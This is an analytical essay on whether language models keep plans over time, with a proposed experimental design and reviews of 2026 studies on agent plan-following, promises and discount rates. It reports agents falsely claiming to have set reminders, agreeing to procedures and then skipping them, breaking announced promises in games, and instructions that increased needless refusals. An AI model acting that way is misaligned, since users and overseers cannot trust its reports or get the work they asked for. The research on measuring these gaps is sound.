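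These were questions of fact, and the effect may be larger or smaller for choices about money. Still, a researcher who asks both questions in one conversation could find perfect consistency in a model that would otherwise reverse its choice. Halevy similarly did not show the students their earlier answers, because people may repeat a choice just to look consistent. Students can still remember what they chose, but a model has no access to its earlier choice in a new conversation.

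### A design with numbers

The researcher tells the model that today is March 1 (day 0) and that it is choosing for a user between $100 on March 31 (day 30) and $110 on April 30 (day 60), with both payments guaranteed and automatic. Later, the researcher asks about the same two payments with March 31 as today's date. A third question, asked on day 0, offers $100 today or $110 in 30 days, so the researcher can check all three of Halevy's conditions.

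An offer of $110 is too high to test most recent models. None of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested required more than about $102 to wait a month, so they would all probably choose the $110 both times. The offer would work for the 2023 version of GPT-4, since 10 percent a month compounds to about 214 percent a year, which is within the range that Goli and Singh estimated. The test therefore needs several amounts for the later payment, such as $100.50, $101, $101.50, $102, $105 and $110. Three of these fall between $100.83 and $102.09, the range in which Gemini 3 Pro should reverse its choice if the extra money it requires for waiting is really due to present bias.

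The researcher then varies three things:

- **The earlier answer.** It is visible if the second question continues the same conversation, and hidden if the question opens a new one. In the note version, a new conversation starts with one line, such as "On March 1 you chose $110 on April 30."
- **The passage of time.** In the stated version, the researcher asks the second question right away and gives the date as March 31. In the real version, the researcher waits 30 days and sends the same text.
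- **New information.** Either nothing has happened, or the user has a $100 bill due on March 31, no other cash, and a $25 fee for paying late. Taking the $100 then avoids a $25 loss and gives up only a $10 gain.

These combine into 12 cells:

| Earlier answer | Passage of time | What the cell shows with no new information | What the cell shows with the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Stated | Whether the choice changes only because the $100 has become immediate | Whether the model takes the late fee into account at all |
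| Hidden | Real | The same, plus the effect of any change to the model or its software | Whether such a change alters the response to the fee |
| Visible | Stated | How strongly the transcript holds the model to its answer | Whether the model drops a visible plan for a good reason |
| Visible | Real | Whether an updated model keeps to its predecessor's answer | Whether an updated model drops its predecessor's plan for a good reason |
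| Note | Stated | Whether one line holds the model as strongly as the transcript does | Whether the model treats the note as a fixed rule |
| Note | Real | Whether a plan survives a month in a product with memory | Whether such a product revises the plan when it should |

The first cell, with a hidden answer, a stated date and no news, is the basic test of time consistency. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model can't observe how much time passes between messages, so waiting a real month adds nothing to this test unless the model or its software changes. Comparing stated and real time therefore measures the effect of updates.

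How the prompt states the time could also affect the result. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) put timestamps on messages and, in a further test, added the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", so the model did not have to calculate it. To check for this effect, half the runs could include "30 days have passed". With a commercial model, the provider's server may insert the real date, contradicting the one the researcher stated. An open-weight model avoids this because the researcher controls the whole prompt.

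With six amounts, 20 starting dates, both orders of the options and 10 runs of each version, each cell has 2,400 answers, and the 12 cells have 28,800 in total. Using 20 starting dates is important because a particular date might push the model towards one option, and running the same prompt more often would only measure that push more precisely.

### Subtracting sampling noise

A model whose answers are partly random will often contradict itself even if its preferences haven't changed. Let p₀ be the probability that it chooses the later payment on day 0, and p₁ the probability that it does so on day 30 in a fresh conversation. If we pair the answers at random, the share of pairs that break the plan by switching from the later payment to the sooner one is p₀(1 − p₁). The share that switch the other way is (1 − p₀)p₁. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves p₀ − p₁, which is zero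 if the model's preferences haven't changed.

Suppose a model chooses the $110 in 80 percent of runs on day 0 and 60 percent on day 30. Then 32 percent of pairs show a broken plan and 12 percent show the opposite change, so the choices differ in 44 percent of pairs. But they would also differ in 32 percent of pairs if the model chose the $110 in 80 percent of runs on both days. In the first case, the net shift is 20 percentage points. With 400 runs on each day, as in this design for a single amount, its standard error is about 3 points if the runs are independent.

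The same subtraction also makes Halevy's results look less dramatic. Of the 117 students, 61 gave inconsistent answers over time, with 37 moving towards the sooner payment and 24 towards the later one. The net shift towards the sooner payment is 13 students, or 11 percent, and Halevy could not rule out an even split between the two directions.

Besides sampling noise, a model may react to small differences in text between the day 0 and day 30 prompts. To measure this, the researcher can repeat the day 0 question with all the dates moved by a week. The delays stay the same, so any change in the answers is a reaction to irrelevant details, and a real reversal should be clearly larger than that change. The researcher must also balance the order of the options on both days. Some models tested by Rios-Sialer and colleagues mostly chose by position, and such a model would seem to reverse its choice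 whenever the order changed.

When the earlier answer is visible, the two answers are no longer independent, so the researcher should calculate the day 30 share separately for each earlier answer. Suppose the model from the example waits in 95 percent of runs after seeing that it chose the $110, and in 15 percent after seeing that it chose the $100. Overall, it waits in 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 15 = 79 percent of runs, almost the same as the 80 percent on day 0, so showing the transcript has hidden nearly all of the 20-point shift.

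### Why a reversal seldom proves time inconsistency

Even a large shift in one direction may not show that people are inconsistent. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a healthy snack about 50 percent of the time when choosing a week in advance, but only 20 percent of the time when the day came. Many economists treat this as a standard example of a preference reversal. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could produce the same numbers.

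Suppose a person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit of satisfaction, and a 20 percent chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy one by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know which it will be should choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. On the day, 80 percent of these people will switch. If 38 percent of people are in this position and the other 62 percent already know how they will feel, then about 50 percent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 percent choose it on the day. Every switch is towards the unhealthy snack, but people switch only because they have learned which snack they prefer, which is a good reason to change a plan.

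Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result about an observer who knows a person's choice in advance and the exact probability of each later choice, but not what the person learns in between. When there are two options, the observer can reject time consistency only if the person reverses every time. If the person keeps to the plan even occasionally, some combination of needs and probabilities would make both the plan and the switches sensible. The result also covers choices along a scale, such as how much work to do this week, as long as the person has one favorite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices whose data meet the standard for rejecting time consistency.

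Estimates of β from revised choices are just as fragile. In one example, people plan to do half of a task in the first period, but when it arrives they do 45 percent on average. The same data imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the researcher assumes about the effort costs and when people learn them. Offering commitment devices doesn't solve the problem, because uncertainty also affects who wants them. There is evidence that such uncertainty matters in practice. In a separate study that measured people's switches to unhealthy food on two occasions, stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 percent of the variation.

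The objection is much weaker for a language model in the first cell of the design. It depends on unobserved information arriving between the two choices. Here the researcher wrote both prompts and knows that only the date changed. The model's answers still vary from run to run, but this randomness carries no information about what the user needs. Strack and Taubinsky themselves say that asking twice can be a sharp test when nothing uncertain happens in between.

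Some doubt remains, because the model may infer more from the prompt than the researcher intended. For example, it may take an offer that still stands after a month as evidence that the payer is reliable, although that should make waiting more attractive. The objection is stronger for an agent that has spent the month reading a user's email, because it may have learned something that gave it a good reason to change the plan.

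### Pricing the options

Strack and Taubinsky's solution is to measure how strongly the chooser prefers an option, in money that arrives much later. In advance, a person might give up $1 of this later money to get the healthy snack. On the day, there is an 80 percent chance that the same person would give up $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20 percent chance that they would give up $5 to get the healthy one. The healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 to them on average. For a consistent person, this average must equal the amount they would give up in advance, so this person is inconsistent, which their choices alone could not have shown.

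For a model, the researcher could ask how many dollars due a year after day 30 would be worth as much as each payment. The chooser from the earlier sections, with β = 0.85 and δ = 0.99 a month, would give these prices:

| Payment | Price on day 0 | Price on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 on day 30 | $112.82 | $132.73 |
| $110 on day 60 | $122.86 | $122.86 |

On day 0, every date is in the future, so β cancels out and the $110 is worth about $10 more. On day 30, the $100 is immediate and β no longer reduces it, so its price rises to about $10 more than that of the $110. Dividing $112.82 by $132.73 gives β = 0.85. An exponential chooser would give the day 0 prices on both days.

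Prices can also show whether a change of plan is sensible or inconsistent. Suppose the day 0 prompt gives a 20 percent chance of an urgent bill, and the model values the $110 at $10 more than the $100. On day 30, it could value the $110 at $15 more if there is no bill and $10 less if there is one. The average weighted by probability is 0.8 × $15 − 0.2 × $10 = $10, which matches the day 0 value, so the model is consistent even though it takes the $100 when the bill arrives.

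The method assumes that nothing learned in between changes the value of the distant money. This is plausible for small sums a year away but less so for large sums that arrive soon, since someone who is short of cash now may still be short then.

A more serious problem is that models often choose one option but set a higher price on the other. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose between two gambles and, in separate conversations, set a selling price for each. The choice and the prices implied different rankings 48 percent of the time with the lowest reasoning settings and 31 percent with the highest. Random variation can't explain most of these conflicts, because 34 and 27 percent of the answers, respectively, would still have conflicted even if they had been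 paired to agree as often as possible.

Delays can cause the same problem. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) argues that people find it hard to compare a distant payment with money today, so they price it too close to the middle of the range on offer. Someone who would choose $8.25 in 30 days over $27 in 750 days may therefore put a higher price on the $27. A researcher should never compare a choice on day 0 with a price on day 30, because the change of method alone could cause a difference. Comparing two prices also carries some risk, since the $100 may become easier or harder to price once it is immediate. The paper's model predicts that reversals between choices and prices will disappear with a suitable change in the unit of value, so it would be useful to check the results by, for example, asking for an equivalent delay instead of a sum of money.

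### Keeping a plan or repeating an answer

If a model sees that it chose the $110 and chooses it again, it may be following a plan or just repeating its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested for simple copying by asking which of two numbers was even and then replacing the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time but its own answer only 8.8 percent of the time, so it was still using the question. When they told the model that the visible answer to a latitude question came from a different model, seeing that answer had almost no effect. The model changed its answer in 33 percent of runs with the first answer visible and 31 percent with it hidden.

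Models may keep to an earlier choice because they give extra weight to text labeled as their own, which is their only record of what they answered. Kumaran and colleagues instead conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with themselves. A test with dated payments could plant a choice that the model rarely makes. If the model keeps to a planted $100 as firmly as to a $110 it actually chose, it is following the record regardless of what it contains. The planted answer may have more influence here than in the even-number task, because a choice between two payments has no obviously correct answer.

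Changing the offer gives a clearer test. If the immediate payment rises from $100 to $112 on day 30, any chooser who prefers more money and doesn't mind getting it early should take it. A model that still chooses $110 on April 30 is repeating its earlier answer. Swapping the option letters between the two days would also expose a model that copies "B" without checking what B now stands for.

A model that keeps a plan should also respond to reasons. It should keep waiting if the prompt adds an irrelevant fact, such as a change in the weather, but take the $100 if the user would otherwise have to pay the late fee. A model with no plan could pass both tests by making the right choice afresh each time. The plan makes a difference only if the model takes the $100 when its earlier answer is hidden but waits when it has a note, which then works as a commitment device. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive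 Disposes* (2026) provides limited evidence that written commitments can have this effect. An agent playing computer games kept to its goals while it had an external record of its commitments, but abandoned them without one in both runs where the researchers could measure this.

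## Whether agents carry out the plans and promises they state

Nobody appears to have run the two-date test, but several studies from 2026 compare what an agent says it will do with what it then does. They often find large gaps, which can have very different causes. Suppose an agent agrees to read 50 files one at a time, but writes its report after reading ten. It may have stopped because finishing early brought a reward sooner. It may have failed to follow the agreement because the text of ten files came after it in the transcript. It may be too unreliable to make 50 correct tool calls in a row. The tenth file may have shown that the other 40 were copies, which is a good reason to stop. Or the agent may never have had permission to open the rest.

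Skipping the full reading could be present bias only if the agent did it to get an earlier payoff and would have chosen the full reading when the work was still some way off.

### Promises that were never possible

A chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message, so "I'll remind you tomorrow" is an empty promise unless the surrounding software can set an alarm or start the model again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can detect such a promise from a single reply, because the agent's tools and settings already determine whether it can keep the promise.

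Researchers sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 37.2 percent of replies, they promised something they could not do, and in another 8.7 percent they falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of replies. It mostly told users that it couldn't help or explained how they could get the result themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every model's replies, including its own.

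The combined failure rate of 45.9 percent for the open models depends heavily on which requests are used. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, because they found almost no usable ones in public chat logs. In tests that also included a customer-support version of the assistant, the open models failed on 52 percent of the template requests, 26 percent of those from a collection of voice commands and 12 percent of those from a customer-support collection. The judge also flagged some acceptable replies as failures, and correcting for this lowers the combined rate to about 31.5 percent.

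Missing information explains only part of the problem. When Tang and colleagues told the open models that they could not act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9 to 25.0 percent.

With a scheduling tool, the models could keep many of these promises, and the failure rate was 14.8 percent. Telling them how the system worked made no difference in this condition. The models promised a reminder but never set it in 7.6 percent of the promises that needed a tool call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details such as a time. They could have kept these promises, so the likely cause is unreliable tool use. Present bias is a poor explanation because setting a reminder takes one call and the model gains nothing by skipping it.

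Stricter instructions telling models to use the tool or decline cut the failure rate to about 5 percent when the models had no tools. But when they had a scheduler, the same instructions made them refuse 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have handled. Having the model rewrite each flagged reply cut the failure rate without tools to about 3 percent, with fewer extra refusals. Rewriting makes the reply honest but does not set the missing reminder.

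### Instructions accepted and then ignored

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied procedures that agents could usually follow. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either read them one at a time or process them all with a single batch call. With the default prompt, the models did not follow the one-at-a-time procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then broke it in all ten of its sessions.

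It is unclear what the models had agreed to. In the paper's opening example, the agent is told to open each file individually, but Shin describes the default prompt only as "check these files", which does not rule out a batch call. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", compliance was 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90 percent for Mistral Small, but only 10 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for GPT-4o. The zero compliance of all six models under the default prompt may therefore be due more to a vague instruction than to broken promises.

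Several of the other experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- **Ability.** After a single corrective message, all 30 sessions in one experiment followed the procedure. GPT-4o, which ignored the explicit ban on batch reading, reached 62 percent compliance when the prompt addressed it as a senior auditor. These models could do the work.
- **Random variation.** Compliance was zero in all 45 sessions of a test at three temperature settings, including 0.
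- **A lost instruction.** Moving the instruction to a different part of the prompt mattered much less than changing its wording. Position explained 9 percent of the variation in compliance, and wording explained 36 percent.

Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0 to 74.7 percent, so having the tool available clearly drew models away from complying. Without it, compliance was 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini but only 24 percent for Llama. Since Llama no longer had the shortcut, it may be unable to carry out such a long series of calls reliably.

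Models also skipped steps when there was no batch tool. In one task they had to find personal data, mask it and then analyze the documents, and they followed this order in only 4 percent of sessions. When the task was to record a reason for every decision, they complied in 97 percent. Shin argues that training rewards what human raters can see in the text, which includes reasons but not the order of tool calls.

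This explanation is plausible, but Shin goes further with a theorem that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The argument shows that such a reward can't distinguish two agents that write the same text but act differently. It doesn't show that training will produce the dishonest one, since an agent that does exactly what it says earns the same reward. Shin also claims that models most often skip legally required procedures, and includes financial audit trails among them, even though models complied 97 percent of the time when the task was to record reasons.

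More usefully, Shin argues that researchers need a log of the agent's actions. Nine people tried to judge from the text alone whether agents had followed the procedure. The majority correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which agents had followed it.

Taking a shortcut to save effort only slightly resembles present bias here, because the models agreed to the procedure and broke it in the same turn. There was no earlier moment at which they might have preferred the longer method. Their agreement isn't evidence of such a preference either, since agreeing took no effort.

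### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent's own plan is better evidence of what it intends than its agreement to someone else's instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, which each wrote a plan and then carried out the task one action at a time, with the plan still in the prompt. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, however many extra actions it took in between.

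| Plans kept | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on software repairs.

These figures are rough, because two people who independently checked 100 ALFWorld runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept its plan. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker's agreement with each of them was similarly weak.

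The models kept long plans much less often than short ones. They could be losing track of the plan as the transcript grows, or they could have a constant chance of error at each step, which adds up over a long plan as small chances of giving in do over the marshmallow task. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek kept 36.7 percent of plans with four or five steps and 21.4 percent of those with six or seven, close to the roughly 37 and 23 percent expected from an agent with an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step. Gemma's rate fell from 49.6 to 4.8 percent, which is far too steep for a constant error rate. Gemma may have lost track of the longer plans, or it may have written longer plans for harder tasks.

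Abandoning a plan can also be sensible. Oota and colleagues compared several ways of running the agent, including one that enforces a fixed plan and one that lets the model revise the plan after each step. These are the shares of ALFWorld tasks that the agents completed:

| Way of running the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
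| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |

Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma a great deal but made almost no difference to Qwen. All three models did better when they could revise the plan than when they had to keep it. The results were less clear for software repairs, where Qwen and Gemma did better with a fixed plan. Each method also organizes the calls to the model differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a plan.

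The paper's most impressive improvement, an increase in DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 48 to 92 percent, comes from a method that carries out several plans and picks the best result. Much of that gain may come from the extra attempts, since another method, which divides the task into subgoals, reached 96 percent after three retries.

None of these tasks offers a small reward for stopping early, so an agent has no immediate reward to prefer over finishing the plan. Departures from the plan are more likely to come from errors, a crowded transcript or useful revisions than from present bias, and the checker cannot distinguish between these three causes.

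### Changes of mind during reasoning

An agent's choice can also change before it acts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received the whole map before each move. The researchers interrupted its written reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction and recorded the probability of each option.

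The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning also included a stated choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A choice stated late in the reasoning may therefore be one the model has already made.

To test whether new beliefs caused these changes, the researchers separately asked the model six questions about its current situation, such as whether there was a wall beside it. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move (2.1 percent) came with a change in any of the six answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

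The other changes may still have had a basis. The model's answers were already about 83 percent correct, so there was often nothing to fix. It could also have found a better route by looking further ahead, without changing its answer about any wall.

The model sometimes failed to use relevant facts that it had reported correctly. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference shifted from a best move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

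Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure this failure directly. Their belief-action gap is the value a model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one, given its apparent beliefs and preferences. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, which suggests that reasoning brings actions closer to beliefs. But the researchers inferred the preferences from the model's moves, and those preferences predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25 percent. Some of the measured gap must therefore come from error in the inferred preferences.

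In the same experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, and this often changed its decision. The model always switched to the suggested move when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 70 percent, and it still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases. A plan could similarly lose its influence if later text in the transcript recommends something else.

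The agents have a complete map, so they can't learn anything new about the grid, and they get no payoff before reaching the goal. Their changes of mind must therefore come from further calculation, mistakes or the wording of their reasoning.

### Asking an agent to commit

One possible remedy for agents that drift from their plans is to tell them to commit. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B with 100 questions that required searching for information. The agent answered each question ten times under three conditions, which differed in what was added at the third step: an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, a neutral text of the same length, or nothing.

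The standard deviation of the number of steps across the ten runs, divided by the mean, was 0.095 with the commitment prompt, 0.132 with the neutral text and 0.112 with no addition. For a question that takes about 12 steps, these are standard deviations of 1.1, 1.6 and 1.3 steps.

More than half of the 28 percent reduction relative to the neutral text arises because variation was higher with the neutral text than with no addition. Compared with the standard agent, the commitment prompt lowered variation by 15 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy didn't improve, at 90.8 percent with the commitment prompt and 92.3 percent without it.

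The measure is also weak evidence of whether an agent keeps its plan, because it compares separate runs. An agent could choose the same strategy in ten runs and abandon it at the same step each time, and it would still score as perfectly stable. To test commitment, researchers would have to record the strategy the agent chose in each run and check whether its later steps followed it.

Settling early can be harmful too. Mehta and Datta compared the model's internal activations at the fourth step across runs of the same question. The activations were about as similar for questions the model consistently got wrong as for those it got right. A prompt that encourages commitment could therefore make an agent stick to a mistake. Such a prompt is also much weaker than a real commitment device, because the agent can still choose any option.

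### Promises broken for gain

The studies discussed so far involve no clear reward for breaking a promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games where a player could gain by breaking one. In the fishing game, for example, each player catches between zero and five fish. With three players, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds nine. Each model sees what it and the other players have publicly announced, then chooses its actual move.

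The models broke their announced promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average, with rates from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The baseline for these figures is how often a model would break its promises if it ignored them. The researchers assigned the promises to the models and covered every possible announcement, so such a model would break 50 percent of them in the three games with two options and 83.3 percent in the three games with six, or 66.7 percent on average.

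GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 percent, which makes its choices look like those of a player who had not read the announcement. The average of 56.6 percent means that the promises had only a little influence on the models as a group.

The models' explanations also support this. A judge model scored the reasons given for 20,428 broken promises, and about half did not mention the promise. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5-mini and 19 percent for Qwen3-235B. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so leaving out the promise doesn't prove that the model overlooked it. Still, for GPT-5-mini at least, indifference to the promise seems more likely than deliberate deception.

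Some of the broken promises also benefited everyone. In one fishing scenario, the model has announced a catch of two fish and the other two players have announced four each. If the model keeps its promise, the total reaches ten and the lake is destroyed. If it catches one instead, the lake survives and the model gets one fish rather than none. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, but it is a sensible response to what the others have announced.

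When the models could profit by deviating, they did so 72.9 percent of the time if it would not harm the group and 38.4 percent of the time if it would. The prompt told them to maximize their own payout, so they may have been following instructions even when they chose selfishly.

Present bias can't explain any of these choices, because every payoff in a game arrives at the same time.

### Designs that separate the causes

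Each possible cause predicts a different result when the researcher changes one part of the situation:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The promise was never possible | Add the missing tool | The agent starts to keep the promise |
| Lost or crowded transcript | Repeat the plan just before each action | The agent departs from the plan less often |
| Lack of ability | Remove the shortcut and ask directly for the promised action | The agent still fails |
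| Sensible revision | Remove the new information and keep everything else the same | The agent returns to the plan |
| Pull of an immediate payoff | Delay the payoffs from keeping and breaking the promise equally | The agent keeps the promise when both payoffs are distant |

It makes sense to rule out impossible promises and lack of ability before looking for present bias, since an agent can't show a preference for an action it can't take.

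Some fixes work without showing why the agent failed. An enforced plan keeps an agent on course whether it would otherwise have forgotten a step or taken a shortcut. Similarly, a corrective message like Shin's both repeats the instruction and signals that the user cares about it. A researcher could separate these two effects by repeating the original instruction word for word in some sessions and adding only "this is important" in others.

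Testing whether an agent remembers its promises requires a gap between the promise and the action. Tang and colleagues mention two such tests, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which examine whether an agent acts on an earlier intention when the right moment arrives. An agent could fail for several reasons, so repeating each test with a reminder at that moment would help show whether it forgot.

To test for present bias, a researcher could change Shi and colleagues' games so that the model makes its own promise and the losses from breaking it come later. Suppose breaking a promise to a supplier gains $5.50 that day but loses $6 of business a month later. On the day, a chooser with β = 0.85 and δ = 0.99 a month values that loss at 0.85 × 0.99 × 6 = $5.05, which is less than the $5.50 gain, so it breaks the promise. A month earlier, the same chooser values the gain at $4.63 and the loss at $5.00,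 so it sincerely intends to keep the promise.

A chooser with the same δ and no present bias would keep the promise on both dates, because it values the $6 loss at $5.94 on the day. A chooser with no present bias but a δ of 0.80 would prefer to break the promise on both dates. The researcher should therefore ask for the model's actual choice in advance as well as its promise, since a model may promise anything when the promise has no consequences. The test also needs a version with no promise, to show whether promising affects the model's choice.

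## Choosing for a user: whose discount rate an agent applies

When an agent chooses between money now and money later for a user, the user does the waiting, so the choice should depend on the user's debts, savings and plans. An agent without this information has to use a default, and the defaults differ widely between models.

### The price of an hour's wait

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured one such default by telling six models to manage a user's appointments and make every decision alone. The user has just arrived for an appointment they have already paid for, has no other commitments that day, and can get part of the price back by sitting in a waiting room. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time. For a 60-minute wait, that amount ranged from €0.20 for Gemini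 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at €5.32.

In at least one scenario, every model tended to reject or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience, which makes no sense whatever price it puts on time. Some turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Written reasoning reduced this problem, but it also lowered the price of an hour in all six models. Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

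He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, repeated the test with five newer models and changed only the user's country, covering all 193 member states of the United Nations. The refund ran from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents, and a model that wanted more than $25 counted as wanting $25. These are the average refunds at which the models accepted an hour's wait, across three wordings of the prompt:

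| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.10 | $20.70 | $15.30 | $15.10 | $16.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.70 | $6.60 | $3.80 | $4.30 | $3.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $2.70 | $6.30 | $3.20 | $2.60 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $5.50 | $8.80 | $6.50 | $5.60 | $6.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $16.20 | $18.50 | $17.50 | $18.20 | $15.40 |
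| Average | $7.50 | $8.80 | $12.20 | $9.30 | $9.20 | $8.70 |

All five models priced an hour highest in Europe, and four priced it lowest in Africa. GLM-5.2's average for Africa is barely above the $1 minimum, so it would accept almost any offer for a user there.

The three wordings described the same situation, but some models' answers depended more on the wording than on the country. Mistral Large 3 had continental averages of $9 to $18 with the first two wordings and answered $25 for every country with the third. The table seems to include the third wording. Without it, Mistral's averages would be about $12 for Africa and $15 for Europe. Claude Haiku 4.5 also switched to $25 for most countries with the third wording, while DeepSeek's and GLM's answers varied much less between wordings.

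These amounts, which He and colleagues describe as time preferences, are not discount rates. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year loses less than a tenth of a cent by receiving a $100 service an hour late. Nearly all of each amount reflects the value of the hour, which the user could have spent on something else.

That may be why the amounts are so weakly related to how patient people are. National patience scores, which come from surveys about money at different dates, explained less than 30 percent of the variation between countries for every model, and only 7 percent for Mistral. Mean income explained more than 80 percent for DeepSeek and GLM, but a person with a high income can still be willing to wait a year for a modest return.

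He et al. take no position on whether the differences are fair. Wages and the cost of a delay vary between countries, so some difference is reasonable, but people could fairly object to an assistant that values their time less because of where they live. A national average is also a poor guide to an individual. A lawyer in Nairobi who charges $40 an hour would do badly if an agent gave up an hour of their working day for $2 because the prompt mentioned Kenya.

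### What a mismatch costs

The cost of applying the wrong discount rate is easy to calculate for choices about money. Suppose a user is content with 5 percent a year, but their agent applies an annual rate of 25 percent to one-month delays, close to Gemini 3 Pro's default. The user would give up $100 now for $100.42 in a month, but the agent requires $102.11. The agent therefore turns down offers between those amounts that the user would have accepted. An offer of $102 is worth $101.58 today at the user's rate, so refusing it costs the user $1.58.

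This adds up if the agent pays a company's bills. Say a supplier takes 1.5 percent off a $10,000 bill for payment a month early. At 5 percent, paying $10,000 in a month is equivalent to paying $9,958 today, so the company should pay the discounted $9,850 now. At 25 percent, it is equivalent to only $9,794, so the agent keeps the cash. The mistake costs $108, or about $1,300 over a year of such bills. (This assumes that the agent treats payments like receipts, which it may not do.)

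If the agent's annual rate is a, the user's is u and the delay is T years, the most the user can lose per $100 is

100 × (e^((a − u)T) − 1).

If an agent discounts at 25 percent a year and its user at 5 percent, the user could lose up to $1.68 per $100 over a one-month delay. A smaller gap between the rates can cause a larger loss over a longer delay. Gemini 3 Pro's default rate for a five-year delay was 9 percent, and a user with a 5 percent rate could lose up to $22 per $100.

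An agent can also be too patient. Many recent models will pass up $100 now for about $105 in a year. A user who owes $100 on a credit card at 22 percent would owe $122 by then, so an agent that waits for $106 instead of taking $100 now to pay off the debt leaves this user $16 worse off.

### Patience in rounds and patience in time

An agent that bargains for its user faces another kind of delay, because every rejected offer adds another round. Between two language models, a round takes seconds. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of patience that bargaining theory usually treats as one. Economic patience is how much the principal, the person or firm the agent represents, loses as real time passes. Strategic patience is a discount factor in the agent's prompt, which reduces the agent's payoff for each extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a profit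 of $500 agreed in the third round counts as 0.9² × $500 = $405.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, the agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players. Applying the discount factors given in the prompts to these rounds removed another 21 to 34 percent of the possible profit, depending on the factors. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, and if the rounds take only seconds, most of this loss would not occur in practice.

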